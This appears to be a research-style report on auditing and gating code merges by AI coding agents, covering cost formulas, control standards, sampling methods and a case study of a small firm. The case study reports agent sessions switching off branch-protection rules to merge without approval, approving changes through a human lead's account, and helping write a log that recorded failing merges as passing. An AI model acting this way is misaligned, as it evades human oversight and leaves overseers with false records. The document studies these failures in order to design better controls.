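p[kH − f·s(H − h)] > g − f·a

The left side is the extra harm the gate avoids, and the right side is the gate's extra cost, here $22.50 per change. The next table changes one input at a time and gives the value at which each result reverses.

| Input | Documentation edit: the gate becomes cheaper when | Build permission: the audit becomes cheaper when |
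|---|---|---|
| Cost of a gate review (*g*) | it falls below about $3.86 | it rises above about $339 |
| Violation rate (*p*) | it rises above about 16.6% | it falls below about 0.067%, or one change in 1,500 |
| Share the gate catches (*k*) | never | it falls below about 7% |
| Harm if not found (*H*) | it rises above about $3,360 | never, even if it falls to *h* |
| Sampling fraction (*f*) | it rises above about 48% | never |

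For the documentation edit, the cost of gate review is the input most likely to reverse the result. A team can lower the average cost by sending only some changes to a reviewer. If a rule on file paths selects one change in ten, the gate costs an average of $2.50 per merged change, the same as the audit. The gate's total for documentation edits then drops to $3.10, below the audit's $4.46. This works only if the paths reliably separate changes that could contain the violation from those that couldn't.

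The decision about the build permission depends most on the violation rate, which the team doesn't know. One violation in 1,500 changes is less than one a month in the invented organisation. A few clean audits of 60 changes can't establish a rate that low, so they don't justify removing this gate.

Some real prices are available for *g*. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* puts the average price of the company's machine review at $15 to $25, depending on the size and complexity of the change. A change may need several rounds. One of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review and correction overnight because the reviewer kept finding a few more old faults. @IT reports that when the team changed its rules for repeat reviews, the average number of reviews before a change passed fell from 2.08 to 1.32. If every round cost the full list price,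 the average cost per change would fall from $31–$52 to $20–$33.

Evidence on *k* is much weaker. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reports that the share of pull requests at Anthropic receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its machine reviewer. Those comments are mostly about bugs, so the figures are of little use for estimating how many role violations a reviewer would stop. But they suggest that an approval is poor evidence of a careful reading.

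The gate's catch rate can also fall as the team sends more changes through it. AWS warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who must approve everything start to approve by reflex. In the build-permission case, if a reviewer catches only 10% of violations, the gate's cost is $475, barely less than the audit's $489. The company would pay $30,000 a month for reviews that give it almost no protection.

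The formulas also rely on averages, but a company that could not survive a single $5 million loss should not treat it like a hundred losses of $50,000. The cost *g* should include the time that finished work waits for a reviewer, which teams often forget to count. *H* is usually a guess, so it makes sense to try a value ten times higher before trusting a result that favours auditing.

### Using the gate and the audit together

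A company can run both controls on the same class of violation. The audit then works only on the violations that the gate missed:

Both: g + f·a + p(1 − k)[f·s·h + (1 − f·s)H]

For the build permission, combining the gate and the audit costs $173.45 per change, compared with $175 for the gate alone, because the audit costs $2.50 and avoids $4.05 of harm. For the documentation edit, the combination costs $28.09, more than either control by itself.

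The small gain on the build permission assumes that auditors notice 60% of the violations that the gate's reviewers missed. They may do worse, because a violation that one reader missed is likely to be harder than average for the next to spot. The audit stops being worthwhile if they notice less than about 37%. AWS advises against letting an agent review its own code, and suggests using a different model for the review where practical. The same advice applies when the gate and the audit rely on the same model.

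One gate review can check for several classes of violation. If the company already pays $25 for a person to check a change for build permissions, having that person also look for stray documentation edits adds very little to the cost. The $25.60 price applies to a gate that checks only documentation. The saving is limited, though, because a long checklist takes the reviewer's attention away from the items that matter.

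The team can put a gate on the few classes that fail the five questions and draw the audit sample from all merged changes, including those that went through the gate. Auditors can then find changes that should have gone through the gate but didn't. The gate's records don't include these changes.

### What control standards accept

Rules may prevent an organisation from choosing the cheaper control. Three widely used sets of rules allow later review, but under different conditions, and all three predate the current generation of coding agents.

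US federal agencies select their controls from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, Revision 5, 2020). Under control CM-5, "Access Restrictions for Change", an organisation must "define, document, approve, and enforce" restrictions on who may change a system. CM-3(7), an enhancement to a neighbouring control, calls for reviewing changes at a set frequency "to determine whether unauthorized changes have occurred". An after-merge audit fits that description well, but NIST lists the review alongside the access restrictions, so an agency could not use a monthly sample to justify giving every AI agent permission to merge.

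Under NIST's CM-3 control, the organisation decides which types of change require formal review and approval in advance. It could exempt edits to internal documentation, provided that it records the decision.

Most US listed companies use the internal-control framework of the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) for their financial reporting. COSO's *Guidance for Smaller Public Companies* (2006) deals with firms that have too few employees to separate duties. Managers in such firms can compensate by reading reports of detailed transactions, or by selecting some transactions and checking the supporting documents, which is close to a sampling audit. Under COSO's 2013 framework, management turns to alternative controls where segregation of duties is "not practical".

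A software company would struggle to meet that condition for some agents' duties. The small firm in COSO's guidance can't afford another bookkeeper, but a company that uses agents can create a second account with narrower permissions in minutes. A shortage of human reviewers is a better justification, but only for replacing some of their reviews with an audit, not for letting one account write, approve and merge a change.

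The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to companies that handle card payments, has the strictest conditions. A company may use a compensating control only if a legitimate and documented technical or business constraint keeps it from meeting a requirement. The substitute must meet the requirement's "intent and rigor", provide a similar level of defence, and be proportionate to the additional risk. It must also go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements, so a company can't offer something it already had to do. An assessor checks these conditions at each annual assessment.

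The invented organisation's audit would fail on the level of defence alone, since it detects 3% of violations and the gate catches 70%. However, the standard does leave room for merging early, because requirement 6.2.3 requires custom software to be reviewed before release to production or to customers, not before merge. A company could therefore merge first, but it would have to review every change before release instead of one in twenty.

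### Review after merge in practice

Reviewing changes after merge is an old practice. Rigby, German and Storey (2008), in *Open Source Software Peer Review Practices*, studied the Apache web server, whose developers used two modes of review. Under review-then-commit, others had to approve a change before it went in. Under commit-then-review, a trusted developer committed the change first, and colleagues reviewed it afterwards. Rigby and colleagues describe Apache's reviews as early and frequent, and the changes as small and complete. They found that a small group of experts, who chose what to review, did most of the work, and they judged the method efficient and effective.

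Two features of Apache limit the comparison with agents. Developers earned the right to commit before review through a record of good contributions, while an agent receives its permissions on its first day. Apache also sent every commit to a mailing list that the experts read, so someone who knew the code might review each change promptly, whereas an audit that samples 5% of changes leaves the other 95% unreviewed.

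Most of the agents' pull requests in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* had neither kind of review on record. Merging such changes counts as commit-then-review only if someone examines them afterward. Without an audit, the team's only detective controls over them are its automated tests and its users' complaints.

#### Approval by risk at Anthropic

The Claude Code team has replaced the single gate with approval by risk. A classifier reads each change and assigns it to a tier, as @IT reports:

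| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can request another human reviewer even when the tier doesn't require one, and changes to some paths always need human review. Unresolved findings from the machine reviews block the merge in every tier, so the low tier has an automated preventive control but no human one. The low tier closely resembles the classes that pass the five questions, because its changes are mostly easy to switch off or reverse.

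Wang says the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop, who can be the author. That would weaken the traditional separation of duties, because when the author is the only human involved, the second judgement comes from a model, quite possibly the one that wrote the code.

Anthropic reports that merged pull requests in the Claude Code codebase more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share that had to be reverted fell by more than 40%. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) notes that nobody has checked these figures independently. The number of bad changes may still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, there would have been 20% more reverts. The figures also can't isolate the effect of needing fewer approvals, because the models improved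 in the same months and the team changed several practices at once. As earlier sections explained, reverts also reveal little about role violations.

Other teams at Anthropic make this choice differently. The team that built the company's new system for storing code still reviews every change, but it checks what the change is meant to do and no longer reads every line, according to the 13 October post quoted in the newsletter Second Thoughts. That may be a sensible way to save effort when looking for role violations, because an auditor also starts from the intent, but it would miss a forbidden edit that the change's description doesn't mention.

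Honeycomb's incidents rose from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 53 in the second quarter of 2026, or 2.9 times as many, while merges rose to about 2.5 times their earlier level. The company concludes that incidents grow roughly in line with the number of changes, and it now aims to make each failure easy to contain. Harm from violations can therefore grow even when an audit finds a constant violation rate. If the invented organisation's merges doubled and *p* stayed the same, the expected harm would also double, and a sample of 60 would cover half as large a share of the merges.

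#### Models that approve

Until recently, reviews by AI models were only advisory. When Anthropic introduced its AI reviewer, it said the tool would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call", ITPro reported. Some companies had already gone further with their own systems. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system of up to seven specialised AI reviewers and a coordinator that approves clean code and blocks merges over serious problems. Cloudflare had run it on tens of thousands of changes by April 2026.

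In September 2026, GitHub began letting its Copilot assistant approve pull requests in a public preview. These approvals count towards the number a repository requires (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*). The feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain file paths, such as documentation and test fixtures. A new commit cancels an earlier approval.

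Anthropic followed on 23 November with Claude Ship, a set of agents that review, repair and approve changes on GitHub. A team using it writes its approval policy in plain language and keeps it as a file in the repository. The Tech Portal reports that, with the right policy and GitHub's automatic merging, a change can reach the shared code without human involvement. Anthropic warns that the product "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

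The company's published example is low-risk. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), a page of documentation had confused a customer, and a product manager asked an agent whether a fix was under way. The agent opened a pull request. The machine review found no blocking problem, a documentation reviewer signed off, the change passed the approval policy, and it merged the same evening.

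Anthropic recommends that most customers first run the approving agent in an observe-only mode. During that period, while people still make the real decisions, a team can estimate *k* by including some known role violations among the changes and counting how many the agent would have approved. Changes to the policy file should always require a person's approval. An agent that could get its own edit to the file merged could widen the set of changes that need no human approval, which is among the most serious kinds of permission change.

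A team that wants human approval can accidentally allow merges without it. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* points out that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the required number, so separation of duties holds only if the branch's protection rules require a person's approval. The guide recommends requiring approval from code owners, who are responsible for particular files. Every path must have an owner, the owners must be people, and agents must have no access to the owners' credentials. The team must also turn off the option to bypass the rules.

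#### Senior approval at Amazon

Amazon reportedly moved in the opposite direction in March 2026, requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relies on an internal email and a briefing that the *Financial Times* obtained. The briefing described a trend of incidents with a "high blast radius" and linked them to changes made with generative AI. The article doesn't compare the number of incidents before and after the rule, so it can't show whether the extra approvals worked.

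The reported rule selects changes by whether AI helped write them, regardless of how much harm they could do. It would require senior approval for an agent's typo fix but only ordinary review for a dangerous permission change typed by hand. In the cost comparison, such a rule adds *g* to every AI-assisted change, although *H* is large for only a few of them. AWS, a division of the same company, advises reserving human judgement for the decisions that need it and allowing lighter checks on low-risk changes.

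## Building a complete and trustworthy record of merged changes

An audit result applies only to the changes on the list the auditors sampled. Suppose the invented organisation's list holds its 1,200 agent pull requests, but agents also pushed 30 changes straight to the shared branch that month. Auditors who examined all 1,200 would still know nothing about the other 30, which may well contain more violations than average because they skipped the usual review and tests.

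### Listing every change on the branch

It is safer to start from the branch itself than from the platform's list of merged pull requests. The auditors fix a start and an end time, list every commit the branch gained in between, and match each commit to a pull request.

A program can do both steps. GitHub's API returns 30 commits per page by default and 100 at most, so a script that reads only one page would miss most of a month with 1,200 merges. GitHub's *List branches or pull requests for a commit (preview)* (2019) introduced a function that returns the pull requests associated with a given commit. People can also find the pull request by hand. GitHub's *Linking merged pull requests from commits* explains that commit pages on a repository's default branch name the pull request that introduced the commit.

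The auditors then account for everything that doesn't match one to one:

| What the auditors find | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A commit with no pull request | Someone pushed directly to the branch | Add it to the population and check who was allowed to push |
| A merged pull request with no commit on the branch | It merged into another branch, often as part of a stack | List it separately and find the pull request that later carried it into the shared branch |
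| One commit for a pull request that had several | The platform squashed them | Count one change and read the original commits in the pull request |
| Several commits for one pull request | The platform merged them without squashing | Group them and count one change |
| A pull request marked "closed" whose code is on the branch | A merge tool added the code by another route | Count it as merged |
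| A pull request from a bot account | A routine dependency update, or an agent's work | Keep it on the list, in a group of its own |

A stack is a chain of pull requests in which each builds on the branch of the one below it instead of on main. Squashing combines all of a pull request's commits into one new commit. This commit has a different identifier from any commit the reviewer approved, so the auditors have to compare approvals with the last commit in the pull request.

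The "closed" case comes from *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), a study of coding agents' published documentation and contract terms. Cursor's merge queue tests and merges pull requests in order, and according to its documentation, some merged pull requests may appear on GitHub as closed. A list built only from pull requests marked "merged" would leave them out.

The auditors should also save the identifier of the branch's last commit at each audit. If next month's history no longer contains that commit, someone has rewritten the branch, and some changes may have disappeared.

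Manji did this matching for the Bashi AI repository. It had 786 merged pull requests: the 772 merges into main and the 5 releases mentioned earlier, plus 9 merges into stacked working branches. Seven commits reached main directly, all in the first two days, while the team was setting up the repository. After that, every commit on main came from a merged pull request.

### Twelve weeks of merges at Bashi AI

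A complete list can still contain unreliable entries, and Manji's study is mostly about that problem. Manji and two software engineers make up the engineering team at Bashi AI, which builds software that reads confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos. The study covers every pull request merged between 21 July, when the repository was created, and 16 October 2026. Manji combined GitHub's records with about 2,240 saved agent session files.

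The four agent roles (orchestrator, project-management, lane and worker) had no GitHub accounts of their own. Manji's sessions used Manji's account, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the rules that protected the branch. The engineers' sessions used the engineers' accounts.

Manji associates 657 of the 786 pull requests with agents. Of these, 229 have an explicit marker, such as a line in a commit naming the agent as co-author. The other 428 have no marker but came from Manji's account, where agent sessions opened nearly all the pull requests. Manji could check 342 of the 428 against session files and confirmed 330. Of the remaining 129 pull requests, 63 came from a bot that updates dependencies. The other 66 came unmarked from the engineers, who also used agents, so the true number may be higher than 657.

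#### Recomputing the gate

Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside accountant examines a service company's controls. Under criterion CC8.1, a company should authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. The criterion doesn't prescribe review by a second person, but Bashi AI chose to offer such reviews as its evidence. Its rule allowed a change into main or production only after someone other than the author had approved it and a required test had passed.

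GitHub can enforce that rule, but Manji wanted to know whether each merge had really met it. A program worked this out from the stored records:

1. It takes the last commit in the pull request as the merged revision.
2. It collects the approvals that other accounts gave before the merge. It leaves out any approval that was dismissed or that the same reviewer replaced with a later review.
3. It checks that at least one remaining approval names the merged revision.
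4. It finds every run of the required test that started on that revision before the merge, including repeats, and takes the latest.
5. It checks that this run succeeded and finished before the merge.

The merge has what Manji calls the core gate property only if both the approval and the test qualify. Suppose a reviewer approves a change at 10:00, an agent adds a commit at 10:05, and the merge follows at 10:10. The reviewer approved a different version of the code from the one that was merged. Such late commits were common at Bashi AI, where from 28 September on GitHub dismissed approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests because the code had changed after the approval.

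| Period (bot merges excluded) | Merges | Approval of the merged revision | Test passed on the merged revision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |

In the setup period, administrators could merge without an approval, and they usually did. In 22 cases another account had approved an earlier revision, and in 264 no other account had approved any revision.

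The team worked under the rule during the transition period, but agent sessions suspended the protection settings for individual merges and then restored them. Most of this happened under an emergency change the team had recorded for a security repair. Of the 18 merges without full evidence, 14 received approval afterwards and 4 never did. Agents had also suspended the settings for about two hours on 25 September. Every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the session files came from an agent session, because the account that let agents approve a change also let them switch off the rule requiring approval.

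Four of the 18 merges also lacked a passing test. The team's merge script had read a summary of the pull request's status instead of the required test's result, and the change log recorded all four as passing.

The six exceptions in the enforced period all date from 14 October. Agents had built a user interface redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, and an engineer had approved all eight. The orchestrator then merged the upper seven into the branches below them within 58 seconds. Each merge changed the pull request underneath, so when the orchestrator reached that one, its approval applied to an outdated revision and its test had not started. The tests ran 8 to 11 minutes later, and all passed.

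These six merges didn't break Bashi AI's rule, which covered only main and production. The combined change, 1,325 lines across 56 files, received a new approval and a new test before it entered main. All 263 non-bot merges into main in the enforced period had the core gate property.

#### Approvals that nobody can trace to a person

For 71 of those 263 merges, the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent session had submitted each of those approvals. The project-management agent reviewed an engineer's pull request, checked that the tests had passed, and approved it through the account, so GitHub recorded an approval by the technical lead. On 57 of the 71, the engineer's change also carried an agent marker, so agents were involved in both the change and its approval, although the record looked like a check by two people.

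The merges passed because the gate compares accounts, and the two accounts were different. Manji had made some of the decisions personally and told the agent to submit them, and had left others to the agent, but kept no record of which were which. Nobody can now establish who decided each of the 71 approvals.

The other 192 merges relied on the engineers' approvals, but those approvals don't show that a person read each change either. Manji had no session files from the engineers' computers. One engineer reported in a short survey that review agents read the changes and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer then checked the findings and decided. The same engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that a problem be fixed first. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both were merged without the fix.

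Farrag and Saber collected documentation for four coding agents and found no page describing a record that anyone had checked an agent's output, although the suppliers' terms commonly make the user responsible for checking it. They may have missed such a page, since later readers refuted five of their eight earlier claims that something was undocumented. Documentation also can't show what records teams keep for themselves.

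Manji expects a SOC 2 auditor to test the changes that reached production, as 43 of the 71 had by the end of the study. Bashi AI plans to disclose the agent-submitted approvals in the system description it gives the auditor.

The study covers one company, one repository and a team of three, and no outside auditor has assessed the evidence. The enforced period lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, manages the two engineers who answered the survey, chose which incidents to record, and wrote the paper with AI assistance. The company can't publish the session files, so outsiders can't repeat the most important step, matching approvals to sessions. Manji checked a random sample of 15 matches by hand, and all were correct. The percentages may not apply to other companies, but the same ambiguity arises wherever an agent can approve through a person's account.

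### What to check on every merge

A team should check every merge for anything that can be determined from the platform's records, and use sampling for questions that need judgement. A random 5% sample of the 273 merges in the enforced period would have contained 14 merges and had about a 73% chance of missing all six exceptions, which the program found. Checking all 786 pull requests took on the order of a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, few enough to repeat on a schedule, although Manji had run the program only once.

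The invented organisation could divide its questions like this:

| Question about a merged change | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did it come through a pull request? | Full check |
| Did another account approve the merged revision before the merge? | Full check |
| Did the required test pass on that revision before the merge? | Full check |
| Did the tester approve or merge anything? | Full check, if the tester has its own account |
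| Did the tester edit files outside `tests/`? | Full check, if briefs list exceptions in a fixed format |
| Did anyone suspend the branch's protection around the merge? | Full check, if the team keeps a history of the settings |
| Did the tester loosen a test in an unusual way? | Sample |
| Did the brief call for this edit? | Sample |
| Did the approver understand the change? | Ask the approver |

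The last question can't be answered from any record. In Manji's survey, one engineer reported usually reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line". Manji recommends periodically asking reviewers what they read and what they rely on.

The full checks also make the sample more useful, because examiners no longer spend time looking up approvals and test results and can spend more on the brief and the code.

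GitHub runs a full check of this kind, on a small scale, on one of its own projects. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes the Architecture Guardian, which runs every weekday and examines the code files changed in the previous 24 hours. A script measures the files, and a small AI model sorts any problems by severity. For example, a file of more than 1,000 lines counts as a serious problem, and a function of more than 80 lines gets a warning. If the check finds a problem, it opens an issue for the team. On 25 May 2026, it finished in 3.8 minutes and found no problems.

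The Guardian looks for untidy code rather than role violations, but its schedule shows how a check meant to cover every change can miss some. Friday's run covers changes up to Friday afternoon, and Monday's run looks back only to Sunday afternoon, so both would miss a file changed on Saturday unless someone changed it again later. Starting each run from the last commit covered by the previous one would fix this.

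A faulty full check can also give the same wrong answer every time, as Bashi AI's merge script did when it read the wrong status. The team should test the program on merges with known defects, such as an outdated approval or a failed test, before relying on it. The program should also run under an account that no agent can use.

### Separate identities for agents

Auditors can't check several of the rules in the tester's role when all the agents share a person's account, because those rules depend on which agent acted. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) explains that when an agent uses a person's credentials, nobody can tell from a later log whether the agent or the person acted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a persistent identifier for each agent, not just for each type of agent or model. Otherwise, if two testers run the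 same model and one edits the billing code, the auditors can't tell which one did it.

Some platforms record part of this. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, a company's audit log can show whether an agent performed an action, which session it came from, and which person started it. The page describes these fields for GitHub's own agent, Copilot. An outside agent that signs in as a person would presumably appear as that person. Smaller companies may not have the log, and Bashi AI's GitHub plan lacked programmatic access to it.

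Agent products also differ in how they label their work. Farrag and Saber report that Copilot's agent appears as the author of its commits, with the person who assigned the task as co-author and a link to the session log. Claude Code names the model in a line at the end of each commit by default, but users can switch this off. It replies to reviewers from the user's account, with only a label in the text. A company that uses both products can't rely on one marker to find all of its agents' work.

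Giving agents their own accounts doesn't by itself stop them from approving changes. On GitHub, an account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews, so the branch still needs the rule described earlier requiring approval from human code owners. Manji recommends both measures, but three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using the lead's account.

### Finding agents that nobody disclosed

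A company that audits only the pull requests labelled as agents' work will miss many that agents helped to write. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, counted such cases among 349,156 pull requests in public repositories. All of these pull requests changed infrastructure code, the files that programs use to set up servers, networks and access rights.

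Barrak and colleagues counted an agent as disclosed if its own account had opened the pull request or its signature appeared in the description or other metadata. They found 10,779 pull requests with disclosed agents. They then searched every commit in the remaining pull requests using 14 rules that match co-author lines, phrases such as "Generated with Claude Code", and agents' email addresses and accounts. This search found another 27,842 pull requests with undisclosed agent work. Bots had opened 1,138 of these, so a team that excludes all bot-opened pull requests from its audit could also exclude agents' work.

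A list of disclosed agent pull requests would therefore have included only 28% of the agent work that Barrak and colleagues could detect. The real share was probably lower, since their rules can't find an agent that leaves no trace in the commits. "Undisclosed" doesn't imply that anyone meant to hide the agent, since readers could see the evidence if they opened the commits.

Barrak and colleagues adapted their rules from *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026), which compared several ways of finding agents across more than 180 million repositories. Searching for Claude Code's own account found 28,154 commits, 3.3% of the 850,157 found by also searching for signatures in commit messages. Some other agents leave a suffix on the author's name. Others leave only a settings file in the repository, which shows that a team uses the agent but not which changes it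 wrote.

The simplest remedy is to include every merged change in the population, whoever seems to have written it, and to record any signs of an agent with each one. Examiners will then spend some time on changes written by people, but leaving out changes without such signs would omit an unknown number of agents' changes from the reported violation rate. The search for signatures should cover the original commits in each pull request, because squashing can remove the signatures from the commit on the shared branch.

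The list should also show which account opened, approved and merged each change. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. The account that submitted the change also merged it in 77.51% of the agents' merged pull requests and 57.63% of the people's. They warn that letting one entity, especially an agent, both write and merge a change may limit independent oversight, and suggest requiring a third party's approval.

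That result needs some care because it counts accounts, and an agent may have written a change under the account of a developer who then read and merged it. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung (2026) studied 29,585 agent pull requests and found that humans made almost all final merges, even with tools whose agents had started at least 96% of the work. But Bashi AI's records would also show a human merging nearly everything, although agent sessions issued most of the merges. A merge by the submitter is therefore a reason to look for an independent approval, and a merge by a human account is weak evidence that a person was involved.

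### Keeping logs long enough and out of agents' reach

Claude Code deletes its session files after about 30 days, so Manji's files reached back only to 14 September and could not show which actions agents had taken in the first eight weeks of the study. A monthly audit has the same problem. If the invented organisation examines October's merges in the first week of November, Claude Code will already have deleted the session files for the earliest ones.

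Logs should be kept for at least as long as the audit interval, the time needed to examine the sample, and the longest look-back period combined. With a monthly audit, two weeks of examination, and a six-month look-back, that comes to about seven and a half months. GitHub's page on agent events covers only the last 180 days, which is too short. Farrag and Saber report that GitHub keeps log entries for Git operations, such as pushes, for only seven days, so a monthly auditor would have to copy them at least once a week.

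Farrag and Saber found that the audit log's entry for a submitted review doesn't show whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented on it. The pull request's own review record does, and Manji's program used that record. The team should save both the log entry and the review record at the time of the merge.

Agents shouldn't be able to alter these records. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* criticises ordinary logging because the party being examined also writes, stores and displays the evidence. At Bashi AI, agents helped to write the change log that recorded the four untested or failing merges as passing. Manji used that log only for dates and causes, and checked every result about the gate against GitHub's records. It is safer to copy each session's log, while the session is running, to storage where agents' accounts can't change or delete anything.

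The same precaution applies to records of who decided. If an agent writes "approved by the technical lead" in a review, that is only the agent's claim. Manji recommends that people record their decisions through a channel that agents can't use, such as an approval from an account whose credentials no agent holds. The team also needs to define what such an approval means. It might mean that the person read every line, or only that they checked the agents' findings and accepted the change. An auditor who doesn't know which can't judge whether the approver did the job.

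## Choosing how many merged changes to audit, which ones, and how often

Once auditors have a complete list of merged changes, the number they should examine depends on the purpose of the audit. If violations are common, a fairly small sample will probably include at least one. Estimating the violation rate with any precision takes several hundred changes. A team that mainly wants to catch its most harmful violations should look where it expects them, because a random sample will usually miss the few changes that matter most. The invented organisation can't serve all three purposes equally well with 60 audits a month, so it should choose among them before drawing the sample.

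### The sample size for finding at least one violation

Suppose a share *p* of the changes on a long list contain a violation, and the auditors pick *n* changes at random. Each pick is clean with probability 1 − p, so all of them are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the team accepts a 5% chance of picking only clean changes, then (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the sample size:

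n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a violation rate of 1%, this is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299. *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), from the US food-safety inspectorate FSIS, derives the same formula and rounds this figure to 300 in its table.

| Violation rate | Changes to audit, long list | Changes to audit, list of 1,200 | Chance that a sample of 60 from 1,200 includes a violation |
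|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29 | 99.8% |
| 5% | 59 | 57 | 96% |
| 2% | 149 | 140 | 71% |
| 1% | 299 | 264 | 46% |

These figures assume that examiners notice every violation in front of them, and examiners who miss some need larger samples.

The invented organisation's 60 audits a month are therefore about right for detecting a violation rate of 5%. If the rate were 1%, the sample would contain no violations in more than half of months. Reaching 299 audits would take five months at the current pace, and combining those months would make sense only if the agents had behaved much the same throughout.

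The team has to choose the violation rate it wants to detect, and it can base that choice on how violations arise. LibreTexts' *Sampling to Detect Disease* notes that a herd rarely has just one sick animal, because infections spread and even other diseases tend to cluster. It recommends basing the rate on the biology of the disease. Role violations with a shared cause also cluster. Suppose a faulty line in the tester's brief leads to a violation in half of the tester's 120 monthly changes. That makes 60 violations among the month's 1,200 changes, or 5%, and a sample of 60 changes has a 96% chance of including at least one. If an agent violates its role only once in the month, the chance is 5%, so the audit is much better suited to finding faulty briefs than isolated violations.

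The 95% confidence level is also a choice. To detect a rate of 1%, FSIS lists 230 samples for 90% confidence and 459 for 99%. *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from the US animal-health service APHIS, suggests a higher level for frequent sampling. With 100 shipments a month, sampling at 95% confidence could fail to detect a problem in five shipments every month, compared with about one at 99%. A company that audits a hundred repositories separately has the same problem.

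Estimating the rate takes more audits than finding one violation. For a margin of error *d*, the usual approximation at 95% confidence is:

n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If the team expects a violation rate of about 5% and wants to know it to within two percentage points, it needs to audit 457 changes from a long list, or about 331 from a list of 1,200. Auditing 60 a month could reveal a large problem but couldn't show whether the rate had moved from 3% to 4%.

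### Why the length of the list hardly matters

The formula doesn't include the number of changes on the list, because the chance that a randomly picked change contains a violation depends on the share of changes that do. That share is 1% whether 12 of 1,200 changes contain violations or 1,200 of 120,000 do.

On a short list, each clean change that the auditors examine leaves the violations concentrated among the rest. After 200 clean changes from the list of 1,200, the 12 violations would be among the remaining 1,000, and the chance on the next pick would have risen from 1% to 1.2%. APHIS gives a formula by Cannon (2001) that allows for this. For *D* violations on a list of *N* changes, 95% confidence and perfect examiners, it becomes:

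n = [1 − 0.05^(1/D)] × [N − (D − 1)/2]

For 12 violations among 1,200 changes, the formula gives a sample size of 0.2209 × 1,194.5, or about 264 changes. Ausvet's *Sample size for demonstration of freedom* is an online calculator for similar problems.

The correction quickly becomes small as the population grows. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), the plant-health treaty's inspection standard, gives the number of units to check for pests in a shipment. To detect a 1% infestation with 95% confidence, inspectors need to check 258 units from a shipment of 1,000, 277 from one of 2,000 and 298 from one of 200,000. A US fuel rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, sets a single sample size of 29 for all populations of 66 or more, assuming 95% confidence and a tolerable error rate of 10%.

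Length does matter if the team cares about the number of violations rather than their rate. Suppose the organisation's merges doubled to 2,400. Detecting a rate of 1%, now 24 violations, would take 281 audits. If the team still wanted to detect as few as 12 violations, it would need 529 audits.

Auditing 5% of merges in every repository is therefore a poor way to set the sample size. The IPPC standard warns that sampling a fixed percentage gives uneven confidence when shipments vary in size. A repository with 100 merges a month would get five audits. If five of those merges contained violations, the sample would have only a 23% chance of including at least one, compared with 96% in the organisation's main repository at the same violation rate.

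### Random, stratified and risk-weighted selection

In simple random selection, a program numbers the changes on the list and draws 60 of them without repeats, so every change has the same chance of being picked. An examiner who instead picks changes that look varied is doing what the IPPC standard calls haphazard sampling. The standard warns that inspectors may have an unconscious bias. For example, an examiner scrolling through pull requests might avoid the very long ones.

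Taking every twentieth change from a random starting point is simpler, but it can bias the sample if the list has a regular pattern. If four agents always merged in the same order, every twentieth change would come from the same agent.

A simple random sample includes few of the rare, dangerous changes. Suppose 100 of the 1,200 changes are high-risk because they touch tests, build files or payment code. A random sample of 60 would include five of them on average. In stratified selection, the auditors divide the list into groups and draw a separate random sample from each. They can then examine a larger share of the high-risk group, as long as they correct for this when they calculate the overall rate.

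Suppose they audit 30 changes from each group and find two violations, both in the high-risk group:

| Group | Changes | Audited | Violations found | Rate in the sample | Estimated violations in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 100 | 30 | 2 | 6.67% | 6.67 |
| Other | 1,100 | 30 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 1,200 | 60 | 2 | | 6.67 |

The estimated violation rate is 6.67 / 1,200 = 0.56%. Dividing the two violations by the 60 audits would give 3.33%, six times as much, because half of the sample came from a group that makes up a twelfth of the list. *AS 2315*, a standard from the US regulator of listed companies' auditors (the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board), describes the same procedure for errors in financial accounts. An auditor who has sampled several groups projects the errors in each group separately and then adds the results.

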